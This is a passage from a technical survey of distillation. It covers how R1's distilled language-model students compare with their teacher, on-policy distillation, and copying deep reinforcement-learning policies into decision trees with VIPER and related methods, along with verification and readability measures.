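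The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers on four tests: AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils; MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The last row shows a model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
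|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

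How much performance a student loses depends heavily on the test. The 7B student keeps 95 percent of its teacher's score on MATH-500, where the teacher scores near the maximum, but only 57 percent on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA, a model can score 25 percent by guessing among the four options. The 32B student keeps 80 percent of the teacher's advantage over guessing, while the 1.5B student keeps 19 percent, even though its raw score is 47 percent of the teacher's.

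The savings also differ between memory and calculation. R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, according to Weights & Biases' *DeepSeek R1 Advancing Large Language Model Reasoning*. A 32B student needs about a twentieth of R1's memory, but because it uses all its weights for every token, it does only about 14 percent less calculation per token. The 7B student does about a fifth as much calculation as R1 but loses much more accuracy than the 32B student.

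Distillation worked much better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model. DeepSeek trained the 32B model in the last row directly for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, but the distilled student of the same size beat it on all four tests, by 25.6 points on AIME. A 32B network can evidently represent a much better policy than direct training found, so most of the shortfall came from training rather than model size, as it did for Ericsson's small mobile-network controllers. The comparison excludes the compute used to train R1, so it doesn't show that distillation needs less compute in total.

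*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests one reason for the difference. The researchers gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. In their tests, the base model limited what reinforcement learning could achieve, but the distilled 7B model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. They attribute this to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher.

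### Training on the student's own text

A student that learns only from its teacher's text practises in situations that a strong model creates. In use, it has to continue from its own words. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no training in how to recover, and the errors can compound over a long answer. On-policy distillation addresses this by changing where the training text comes from:

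1. The student writes an answer, or part of one.
2. The teacher reads the same text and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token receives a penalty of ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability).
4. An update to the student makes tokens with a high penalty less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gave it 5 percent, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. On average, the penalty equals KL(student‖teacher), usually called the reverse KL. The penalty gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer. The version that needs the least compute scores only the token that the student chose. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses the student's 16 most likely tokens and applies the method earlier in training, to continuations of ordinary text.

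Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated the question as plain arithmetic and answered incorrectly. The words that began the wrong lines of reasoning received high penalties, while the wrong final answer received almost none because it followed predictably from the preceding words.

Thinking Machines reproduces results from the Qwen team's report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A student model fine-tuned on written answers scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 55.6, 61.3 and 63.3 percent, in the same order. The GPU hours exclude the initial fine-tuning, whose GPU time the Qwen team did not report.

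Thinking Machines, an AI company, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 prompts with written answers, and the model scored 60 percent on AIME 2024. A short period of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70 percent, a difference of three problems on the 30-problem test. The company calculates that distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than continued fine-tuning would have, depending on whether the compute the teacher used to write the answers is counted. But it didn't run the longer fine-tuning and instead extrapolated the result to 2 million prompts. Both methods also start with fine-tuning on the same 400,000 prompts, and counting that compute reduces the advantage to between 3.4 and 4.4 times.

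The teacher in that experiment was the finished Qwen3-8B, the same size as the student, because it worked slightly better than the 32B model. The result therefore concerns training efficiency and is little evidence of how much performance a model loses when it is made smaller. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Qwen3-8B had itself learned to reason by distillation from a 235-billion-parameter teacher, without a reinforcement-learning stage.

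On-policy distillation can also reduce the compute needed to run a model without shrinking the network. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that the method can cut the length of a student's answers by more than half with no reliable change in accuracy.

### Abilities that the main benchmarks miss

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained language models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT by fine-tuning them on conversations with it. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general academic questions, these models did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often false, and raters without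 expertise missed the errors.

Imitating one narrow ability worked much better than imitating ChatGPT broadly. A student model trained on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 synthetic questions about facts in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's performance on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that weak base models were the main obstacle to broad imitation.

The old criticism doesn't fit R1's students, because their gains are on problems with checkable answers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student trained on R1's answers closely copied R1's style but had probably learned more than surface patterns, since it also reasoned more flexibly than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The gains are still uneven. On Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* page, the 32B student scores 56 percent on practice AIME problems, compared with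 8 percent for an Anthropic model from October 2024. The student does worse than that model on BALROG, a set of games (20 percent against 33), and on LiveBench, a broader test (46 percent against 59).

Those figures compare two unrelated models, so they can't show what distillation changed. Comparing a student with the model it started from can show this, and the results are mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that fine-tuning for reasoning often lowered scores on tasks that need no reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics tended to improve them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning made a Gemma model worse on every task outside the training domain, while a Qwen model improved on knowledge and planning but got worse in many other areas. Reinforcement learning caused forgetting too. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting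 in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which included R1's students among its reasoning models, found little forgetting overall, but a moderate amount on knowledge and a lot on questions about culture. The starting model seems to matter about as much as the training method.

The students also make more false statements. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested R1's students of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on three truthfulness benchmarks and found markedly more errors than in ordinary models of the same families and sizes. Distillation may not be the specific cause, since models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning showed the same pattern.

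A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports an average mismatch of 12.7 percentage points for R1's 14B student on trivia questions, 1.5 points more than for its ordinary counterpart. For Qwen3-14B, also trained without reinforcement learning, the mismatch was 18.3 points, an increase of 7.3. Calibration also worsened by 4.2 points in a model trained only by reinforcement learning, but improved in one trained by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) likewise found better calibration when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found reasoning models better calibrated than ordinary ones on knowledge questions, but it doesn't separate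 out the distilled models.

The form of the teacher's signal also affects the student's calibration. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated at predicting the next token. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token were overconfident, and more training made their calibration worse.

A student may not acquire some of its teacher's properties because the training data wasn't meant to convey them. R1's training included a safety stage with 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that no such training is documented for R1's students. A student can come close to its teacher in mathematics but refuse dangerous requests less reliably, a difference that mathematics scores don't measure.

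### Lower running cost without readability

The reliable benefit of distillation is a model that needs less memory and usually less calculation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes R1's students as standard dense networks. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, 24,000 times as many as the smallest Atari student, and neither model is interpretable.

The students write out their reasoning in ordinary language, and this text is readable partly because DeepSeek constrained the teacher, R1. An earlier version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The network's internal calculations are still unreadable, though, and the text may not describe them. Making those calculations more readable still requires a student with a restricted form, such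 as sparse copies of a language model's layers or a decision tree.

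## Deep policies copied into decision trees: the VIPER algorithm

A decision tree policy chooses each action through a chain of threshold comparisons. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents a tree trained on the MountainCar task. Its main rule is to accelerate left when the car is moving left and right when it is moving right. This adds speed on every swing until the car reaches the top of the hill.

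Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning. A neural network improves through many small changes to its weights, each of which slightly changes its outputs. A small change to a tree's threshold usually has no effect, but it sometimes sends a whole group of states down a different branch. Fitting a tree to labelled examples is much easier, and a trained network can supply the labels because it outputs an action for any state. Copying a network is therefore a common way to obtain a tree policy.

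### Why plain copying fails

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which fits the student to recorded pairs of the teacher's states and actions. Dahlin and colleagues used it for CartPole. If a tree trained this way for the 200-step CartPole task picks the teacher's action in 99 percent of the teacher's states, it has an 87 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 200 steps. Mistakes can then compound, because the pole may lean further than in any of the recorded states. If the first mistake always dropped the pole, the student would average fewer than 90 of the 200 points.

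Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, give the general result. Let J be a policy's total cost over T steps, with each step costing at most 1, and let ε be the student's error rate on the teacher's states. Then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T² × ε.

T is squared because there are T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. For the CartPole student, T² × ε is 400, twice the maximum score, so even a student that scored zero would satisfy the guarantee.

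DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm from 2011, repairs this by collecting examples in the states that the student reaches:

1. Let the teacher play, and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a student to the records.
3. Let the student play, and record what the teacher would have done in every state the student reached.
4. Fit a new student to all the records so far, then go back to step 3.

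If one student lets the pole lean too far, the next is trained on examples of how the teacher would right it. On-policy distillation of language models uses the same principle. However, the teacher has to be available throughout training. Li and colleagues also object that the teacher might never encounter some of the added states, which still affect the tree's structure.

### VIPER step by step

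DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this made its trees much larger than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the teacher's Q-values. It runs for N rounds of M games each (80 rounds of 10 games for Pong):

1. Start with an empty dataset and let the teacher be the first player.
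2. Let the current player play M games. Label every state it reaches with the action that the teacher would take there.
3. Add these labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole dataset, with each state's chance of selection proportional to the weight V(s) − min Q(s,a).
5. Fit a decision tree to the training set. This tree is the player in the next round.
6. After N rounds, test all the trees and keep the best one.

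In step 4, V(s) is the teacher's estimate of future reward from state s, and min Q(s,a) is its estimate if the worst available action is taken first. The weight is therefore the estimated reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. In an invented Pong example, the three actions have Q-values of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 when the ball is far away, so the weight is 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the Q-values might be 0.90, 0.85 and −0.95, so the weight is 1.85. VIPER would draw the second state about 92 times as often as the first.

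Step 5 uses CART, a standard algorithm from the 1980s. At each node, CART picks the comparison that best separates the examples by action and never changes it later. A state that appears 92 times in the training set has 92 times as much influence on these choices as a state that appears once, so the tree tends to use its limited nodes on states where mistakes lose a lot of reward.

When a teacher provides only a probability for each action and no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability instead. This measures how strongly the teacher favors an action rather than how much reward a mistake would lose, and a teacher can give one action a high probability even when the choice hardly affects the reward.

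### What the bound guarantees

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for the general method behind VIPER:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T × ε + lower-order terms.

J is again a cost, here the negative of the return. The error ε is now the lowest average weighted error that any policy in the permitted class achieves on the states that the successive students reached. The corresponding bound for DAgger is u × T × ε, where ε is unweighted and u is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the return. In CartPole, u can be as large as T, because dropping the pole loses all later points.

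With 200 steps and a 1 percent error rate, DAgger's bound on the loss is 400 points wherever the errors occur. If every error occurs in a state with a weight of 1, the weighted ε is 0.01 and the new bound is only 2 points, plus the lower-order terms. The new bound rises to 400 if every error occurs in a state with a weight of 200, so the improvement depends on avoiding errors in the critical states.

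The bound gives no guarantee for trees. Its proof needs a learner whose performance over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy, and such learners need a convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which trees don't have. VIPER uses CART as a heuristic, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover it. Even for students that meet the condition, ε can be large if no policy in the class can copy the teacher well. The bound also compares the student with its teacher, not with the best policy in the student's class, so it can't show how much a better search would improve the student.

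### High fidelity with no reward

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show that ranking students by fidelity can put them in the wrong order. With the size parameter k set to 3, the example has seven cells in a row, numbered −3 to 3, and a time limit T of 12 steps. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left, right or down. Moving down from cell −2 earns a prize of 12. Cell 3 holds a slightly smaller prize, such as 11.5. The game ends when the agent collects a prize, leaves the row or tries a move that doesn't exist in its cell. The teacher goes left, left and down, and earns 12.

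Suppose the student has to use the same action everywhere, and the choice is between always left and always right.

| Student | Cells visited | Agrees with teacher in | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Always right | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 of 4 | 11.5 |

The left-moving student makes one mistake, in cell −2, where it walks past the turning to the large prize. The right-moving student disagrees with the teacher in cells 0, 1 and 2, where the teacher would turn back towards the larger prize, but it loses only half a point.

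Weighting each disagreement by V(s) − Q(s,a), where a is the student's action, corrects the ranking. The left-moving student's step from cell −2 has a weight of 12. The right-moving student's steps from cells 0 and 1 have a weight of 0, because the teacher could still turn back in time, and its step from cell 2 has a weight of 0.5. The totals, 12 and 0.5, are exactly the return that each student loses. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these weights over the states a student visits always equals the return that student loses.

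The example supports weighting by this exact loss better than it supports VIPER's weight, which treats every mistake as if it were the worst action. In cells 0, 1 and 2 the worst action is down, which ends the game and gives a loss of 12. The weighted errors are then 12 for the left-moving student and 36 for the right-moving one, so VIPER's weight also favours the student that gets no reward. If the minimum covered only the moves that exist in each cell, the totals would again be 12 and 0.5.

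Researchers still report fidelity, partly because it is easy to measure. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a 100-leaf tree to imitate a policy that switches connections in a power grid. The tree chose the teacher's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test states, and agreement rose to 99.9 percent when they counted a match among the top three actions. Neither figure shows whether the disagreements are near-ties or mistakes that would overload a line.

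### Pong, cart-pole and a running robot

VIPER's trees matched their teachers on three of the four tasks that Bastani and colleagues report.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. In this version of cart-pole, the cart has to move right while balancing the pole, and the three-node tree for cart-pole contains a single comparison. All three ties are at the maximum score.

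On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, one point less, VIPER needed only 127 nodes, about one-sixth as many, and DAgger needed 3,459. VIPER's advantage may be smaller for very small trees. Marton and colleagues compared it with a simpler DAgger-style method and found similar performance for trees small enough for a person to read.

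The Pong tree received the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of its own paddle. A separate step extracted these numbers from the images, whereas the teacher, a DQN, worked from the pixels. The tie therefore shows that a tree can replace the part of the network that decides how to move, given the objects. It doesn't show how much performance would be lost by replacing the part that finds them, and the 769 nodes don't include that step. Bastani and colleagues consider restricting the tree to such inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems, where verification needs a description in terms of objects anyway. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as limited to settings with few inputs and poorly suited to continuous control.

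On half-cheetah, a continuous control task with a simulated two-legged runner, the tree kept 96 percent of its teacher's return but needed almost 10,000 nodes, and the teacher was not strong. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a better half-cheetah teacher had an average return of 8,898, while a distilled tree with its size capped at 1,024 averaged 5,023.

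### Proving that a policy is safe

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. In toy Pong, the ball's motion and the tree's decisions both follow linear formulas that vary by region. This let the researchers write "the paddle misses" as a set of linear inequalities and give it to Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying them or proves that none exist. They had Z3 search for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, every ball keeps returning and the player never loses.

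Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle oscillates and can miss it. The tree's average return over 50 test games was perfect, so testing had not revealed the fault. The original network does not fail in this case, which means copying introduced this failure, but the researchers had no way to check whether the network had others. Adding one comparison at the top of the tree fixed the fault, as did lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses. The proofs assume a frictionless model in which the ball's vertical speed never falls below a set minimum.

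The guarantees for cart-pole are weaker. Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also tried to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles into balance instead of merely staying above the failure angle. Neither the network nor the tree was stable, because the reward did not require it. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to copy a controller from classical control theory instead of the network. The resulting three-node tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, was provably stable near the balance point under a more accurate approximation of the physics.

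For Atari Pong, the VIPER paper measured how far the inputs could shift before the policy changed its action. This took less than three seconds per state for VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's larger one. For a comparable neural network, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

A tree can be easy for a computer to check and still too large for a person to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies the approach to teams of agents that exchange messages. At a depth of 15, each agent's tree has about 1,800 comparisons over 50 input features.

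Reading a small tree can reveal faults that a good score does not show. Marton and colleagues trained a tree that consistently solved DistShift, a grid world in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal. When they read the tree, they saw that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, which happened to lead to the goal. The agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but the fault could not be seen in their weights. A new tree trained on random layouts reached the goal in the changed environments too.

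### Searching for a good small tree directly

Copying works poorly if no good small tree closely matches the teacher's policy. To measure the loss, Vos and Verwer gave VIPER a perfect teacher and compared its trees with those their exact solver found by direct search. They limited both methods to trees with at most seven comparisons and to two hours of running time. The table shows some of the results on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1.

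| Task | VIPER | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Direct search did better than VIPER on 8 of the 13 tasks, tied on 3 and did worse on 2. In frozen lake, the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the largest map, VIPER's tree used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's moves on the right side, which the agent never reached under the tree's control, and it steered the agent into holes on the left. In XOR, the correct action depends on two coordinates together, so no single comparison looks useful at first, and a greedy algorithm such as CART tends to choose badly. Much of the loss on XOR may come from how VIPER fits its trees rather than from imitation.

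Exact search ran out of time on tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) handles larger problems by breaking the search into rounds. Each round evaluates the current tree and then solves for the tree that most improves on it. The tests used tasks of up to 7,958 states and gave each method one hour. Starting from five minutes of Vos and Verwer's search, SPOT beat a full hour of that search on 5 of 9 tasks, tied on 1 and lost on 3. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.64 on a network protocol called firewire, but fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on a game where a tiger chases an antelope. Unlike exact search, SPOT does not prove that its final tree is the best of its size. It also still needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which rules out most games and robots.

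Vos and Verwer removed that requirement in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their algorithm, DTPO, starts with a single-leaf tree that gives every action the same probability. In each of 1,500 rounds, it plays 10,000 steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, raises the target probabilities for those actions, and fits a new tree to the targets.

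With trees of at most 16 leaves, VIPER had a higher return than DTPO on 10 of 17 tasks and a lower one on 7, averaged over three training runs. Most of the large differences come from VIPER's teacher, a DQN. On a three-dimensional navigation task, the DQN and VIPER both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3 and a PPO network 53.2. On the 12 by 12 frozen lake, VIPER scored 0.62, close to its teacher's 0.64, but DTPO scored only 0.15. VIPER's result shows that a 16-leaf tree can score at least 0.62 there, so DTPO's low score is a failure of training. Optimising the tree directly, as DTPO does, removes the dependence on a teacher but can still produce a poor tree.

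SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, adjusts a single tree by gradient descent. The tree uses hard thresholds when it acts, but the training updates treat each threshold as a smooth slope. The copied trees in the table come from the simpler method that Marton and colleagues compared with VIPER, and the sizes are averages over several tasks.

| Policy | Nodes | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar | Pendulum |
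|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |
| Tree, SYMPOL | 50.5 | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Tree, copied (depth 5) | 60.3 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Tree, copied (depth 8) | 291.6 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |

On Pendulum, the copied tree of depth 5 scores 1,060 points below the network, while the SYMPOL tree scores only 132 below. At least 928 points of the copied tree's shortfall therefore came from training, not from the limits of small trees. Vos and Verwer's 2024 comparison found the opposite ranking on a version of Pendulum with only two actions, where VIPER's copied tree scored −207 and DTPO's directly trained tree scored −628. The better method seems to depend on the task, the teacher and the kind of action. On LunarLander, SYMPOL beat the copied trees but still scored 298 points below the network, and the experiment can't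 show how much of that gap a better search would close.

Another response is to keep the teacher but measure the loss from each wrong action more accurately. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the exact loss from the three-action example with its sign reversed. Li and colleagues fit trees to recorded play by maximising the total advantage, so each wrong action is weighted by its own loss instead of the loss from the worst action. This alone works only for large trees. A small tree departs from the teacher often enough to reach states that the recordings don't cover, so they add a fixed penalty for every disagreement. Although fidelity is a poor measure of lost return, this penalty helps to keep the student in states for which it has data.

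Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, combine the same two terms, but their students are linear formulas, not trees. They trained on as few as three recorded episodes of a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, many of which had the same effect. Adding the advantage gave a higher and steadier return than plain imitation. On a MountainCar task with 50 actions, plain imitation was sufficient, which they attribute to small errors having little effect in that task. They also copied a stock-trading agent and found that its student followed a simple rule of buying when the quantity bid for exceeds the quantity on offer and selling short when it is smaller. The simulation charged no transaction costs, so the rule's profit is weak evidence that it would make money in a real market.

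## Forty thousand distilled policies compared for readability and reward

Counting nodes works for comparing one tree with another, but not for comparing a tree with a formula or a small neural network. Kohler and colleagues proposed two measures that apply to all of these forms and don't require human readers, and used them on about 40,000 distilled policies.

Their teachers were expert networks from a public collection. The students came in 15 classes:

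- Linear policies compute a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and take the action with the highest sum. If the action is continuous, the sum is the action.
- Decision trees have 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128 nodes.
- Oblique trees come in the same five sizes, but each comparison can combine several inputs.
- Neural networks come in four sizes, from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16.

The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems such as CartPole and LunarLander, four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and four Atari games in a version that supplies object positions instead of pixels. About 35,000 of the policies come from classic control, 5,000 from the robots and only 400 from Atari, so most of the data covers the easiest tasks.

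Kohler and colleagues trained the students with behaviour cloning, DAgger and VIPER, a weighted version of DAgger. DAgger worked better than behaviour cloning on both classic control and robot tasks. Students almost always matched their teachers on classic control. On the robot tasks and Atari games, they fell short on average even with the best imitation algorithm, but that average includes very small students, such as four-node trees and 2 × 2 networks.

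### Rewriting policies as plain code

Following Lipton's division, inference time (seconds per action) is a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and file size (bytes) is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Time and size can mislead if they are measured on policies in their usual software form. A machine-learning library stores a policy in a packed format and processes many numbers at once, shortcuts that a human reader doesn't have. In this form, policies of the same class had nearly the same time and size even when they had very different numbers of parameters. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that does one sum or comparison at a time, and ran all the programs on the same type of processor.

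One of their unfolded programs is a linear policy for MountainCar. It computes three scores:

- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- no push: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. The policy therefore accelerates the car in its direction of travel. Marton and colleagues read the same rule from their tree, but here a reader has to try a few values to find it.

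Two policies can rank in opposite orders on time and size, because the one that is quicker to follow for a single decision can be much longer to read. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land softly between two flags, and the policy uses eight numbers to choose among four actions. A network with two hidden layers of two units each needs 28 multiplications per decision, but its text takes only a few lines. A balanced tree with 127 comparisons uses only seven of them per decision, but its text runs to nearly 400 lines.

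Inference time is also only a rough guide to human effort. A computer takes about as long to multiply a velocity by 22.592 as to check whether it is below a threshold, but a person finds the check far easier. Inference time therefore probably understates the advantage of trees over formulas.

Kohler and colleagues compared their measures with earlier user studies of classification models rather than running their own tests with people. Those studies found trees easier to understand than formulas and networks. Inference time gives the same ranking, but file size can reverse it. Kohler and colleagues count the reversal as agreement with Lipton's point that a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact network. This is a weak test of the measures, because either ranking would have agreed with something in the literature.

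They also compared the measures with the time a program takes to prove facts about a neural network. A typical question for LunarLander is whether the policy ever thrusts towards the ground when the craft is already close to it. They generated 500 random questions of this type per task and found that verification time fell exponentially as networks became faster and smaller. This shows that the measures track how hard a network is for a computer to verify. The comparison covers only neural networks, because trees need different verification software and their times would not be comparable.

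### Which form does best on which task

To compare reward with readability, Kohler and colleagues kept the highest-scoring policy of each class on each task and ran it for another 100 episodes. The new episodes reduce the chance that a policy looks good only because it was lucky in the episodes used to select it.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Score that counts as solved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
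| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | A small neural network gives the best trade-off |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,000 | Some fairly readable students solve it |
| Pong | 20 | 14 | A tree gives the best trade-off |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,000 | No student solves it |

On LunarLander, students can become more readable up to a point without losing reward. A network's advantage there may come from the task, since the right moment to fire an engine depends on speed, height and angle together. A formula can combine these in one line, whereas an ordinary tree has to approximate the combination with many thresholds. A later experiment fits this explanation. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copied a PPO agent for LunarLander into a linear policy fitted by logistic regression and into a decision tree. The linear policy kept 99.1 percent of the teacher's return and the tree 81.8 percent. With a DQN teacher, the linear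 policy agreed with the teacher in 73 percent of states, compared with 78 percent for the tree, but earned over four times the tree's return.

On Pong, the less readable students failed to solve the game, which reverses the usual trade-off between readability and reward. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity acts as regularisation and helps a policy cope with new situations. However, the failed networks may simply have been badly trained. The teacher is also a network, and it reaches the threshold for solving the game because the researchers set each Atari threshold at the lower of the teacher's score and a human's. They fitted the small networks with a library's default method and trained only five students of each class per imitation method on Atari.

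In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine with 18 possible actions, and no student reached 2,000 points. This failure doesn't rule out a readable policy that can play the game either, because a larger tree or a better search might solve it. The largest tree had 128 nodes, while VIPER's tree needed 769 for a perfect score on Pong, a much simpler game.

Another way to get low readability scores on Seaquest is to count only part of the policy. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares a fully rule-based policy, which has 16 rules and averages 23.56 condition checks per decision, with a system that needs two to four rules and at most three checks. The smaller system's rules choose among skills, but each skill is a neural network that chooses the joystick moves, and the counts leave these networks out. This design may be sensible if an overseer mainly wants to know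 which skill the agent is using and why, but the low counts don't mean that the whole policy is readable.

A student can also count as having solved a task while earning much less reward than a good network. Kohler and colleagues set some of the thresholds for "solved" by judgement, especially for the robots, where they found the standard ones too strict. Their HalfCheetah threshold is 3,000. In the pruning experiments described below, a network trained with the same algorithm as their HalfCheetah teachers averaged 8,898, about three times as much.

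### The number of inputs

Kohler and colleagues next asked which properties of a task predict how readable its good policies are. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict each policy's inference time and file size from seven properties of its task. Each property receives an importance score from the forest, and the seven scores sum to 100.

The number of values in the state was the most important property for inference time, with an importance of 80.87. The length of the teacher's episodes came second at 11.39, and the number of actions had an importance of 1.41. The number of values in the state also ranked first for file size, at 35.52, followed by three properties related to reward: how far the teacher exceeded the threshold (17.37), the teacher's reward (16.80) and the threshold itself (14.26). Inference time depends mostly on the number of values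 in the state, but file size also seems to depend on how hard the task is.

Some of this follows from the number of inputs and actions. A linear policy needs 6 multiplications per decision for MountainCar, which has two inputs and three actions, and 3,240 for Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 actions. Networks also need more multiplications as inputs are added, regardless of the game's difficulty, but an ordinary tree doesn't, because it can work without using most of the inputs.

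The sample of tasks is also small and uneven. Three of the Atari games have 180 or more values in the state, and none of the other 13 tasks has more than 24. Those three games differ from the rest in other ways, such as how many objects move at once. The result suggests that readable policies are hard to find when there are many inputs, but it can't separate the effect of the inputs from the other difficulties of these games. Adding irrelevant inputs to an easy task would test the effect of input count more directly.

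### Cutting trees down after training

Kohler and colleagues fixed the size of each tree before training it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Mark Ringer and Michel Tokic instead grew trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then removed branches. The table shows average rewards before pruning.

| Task | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
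| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
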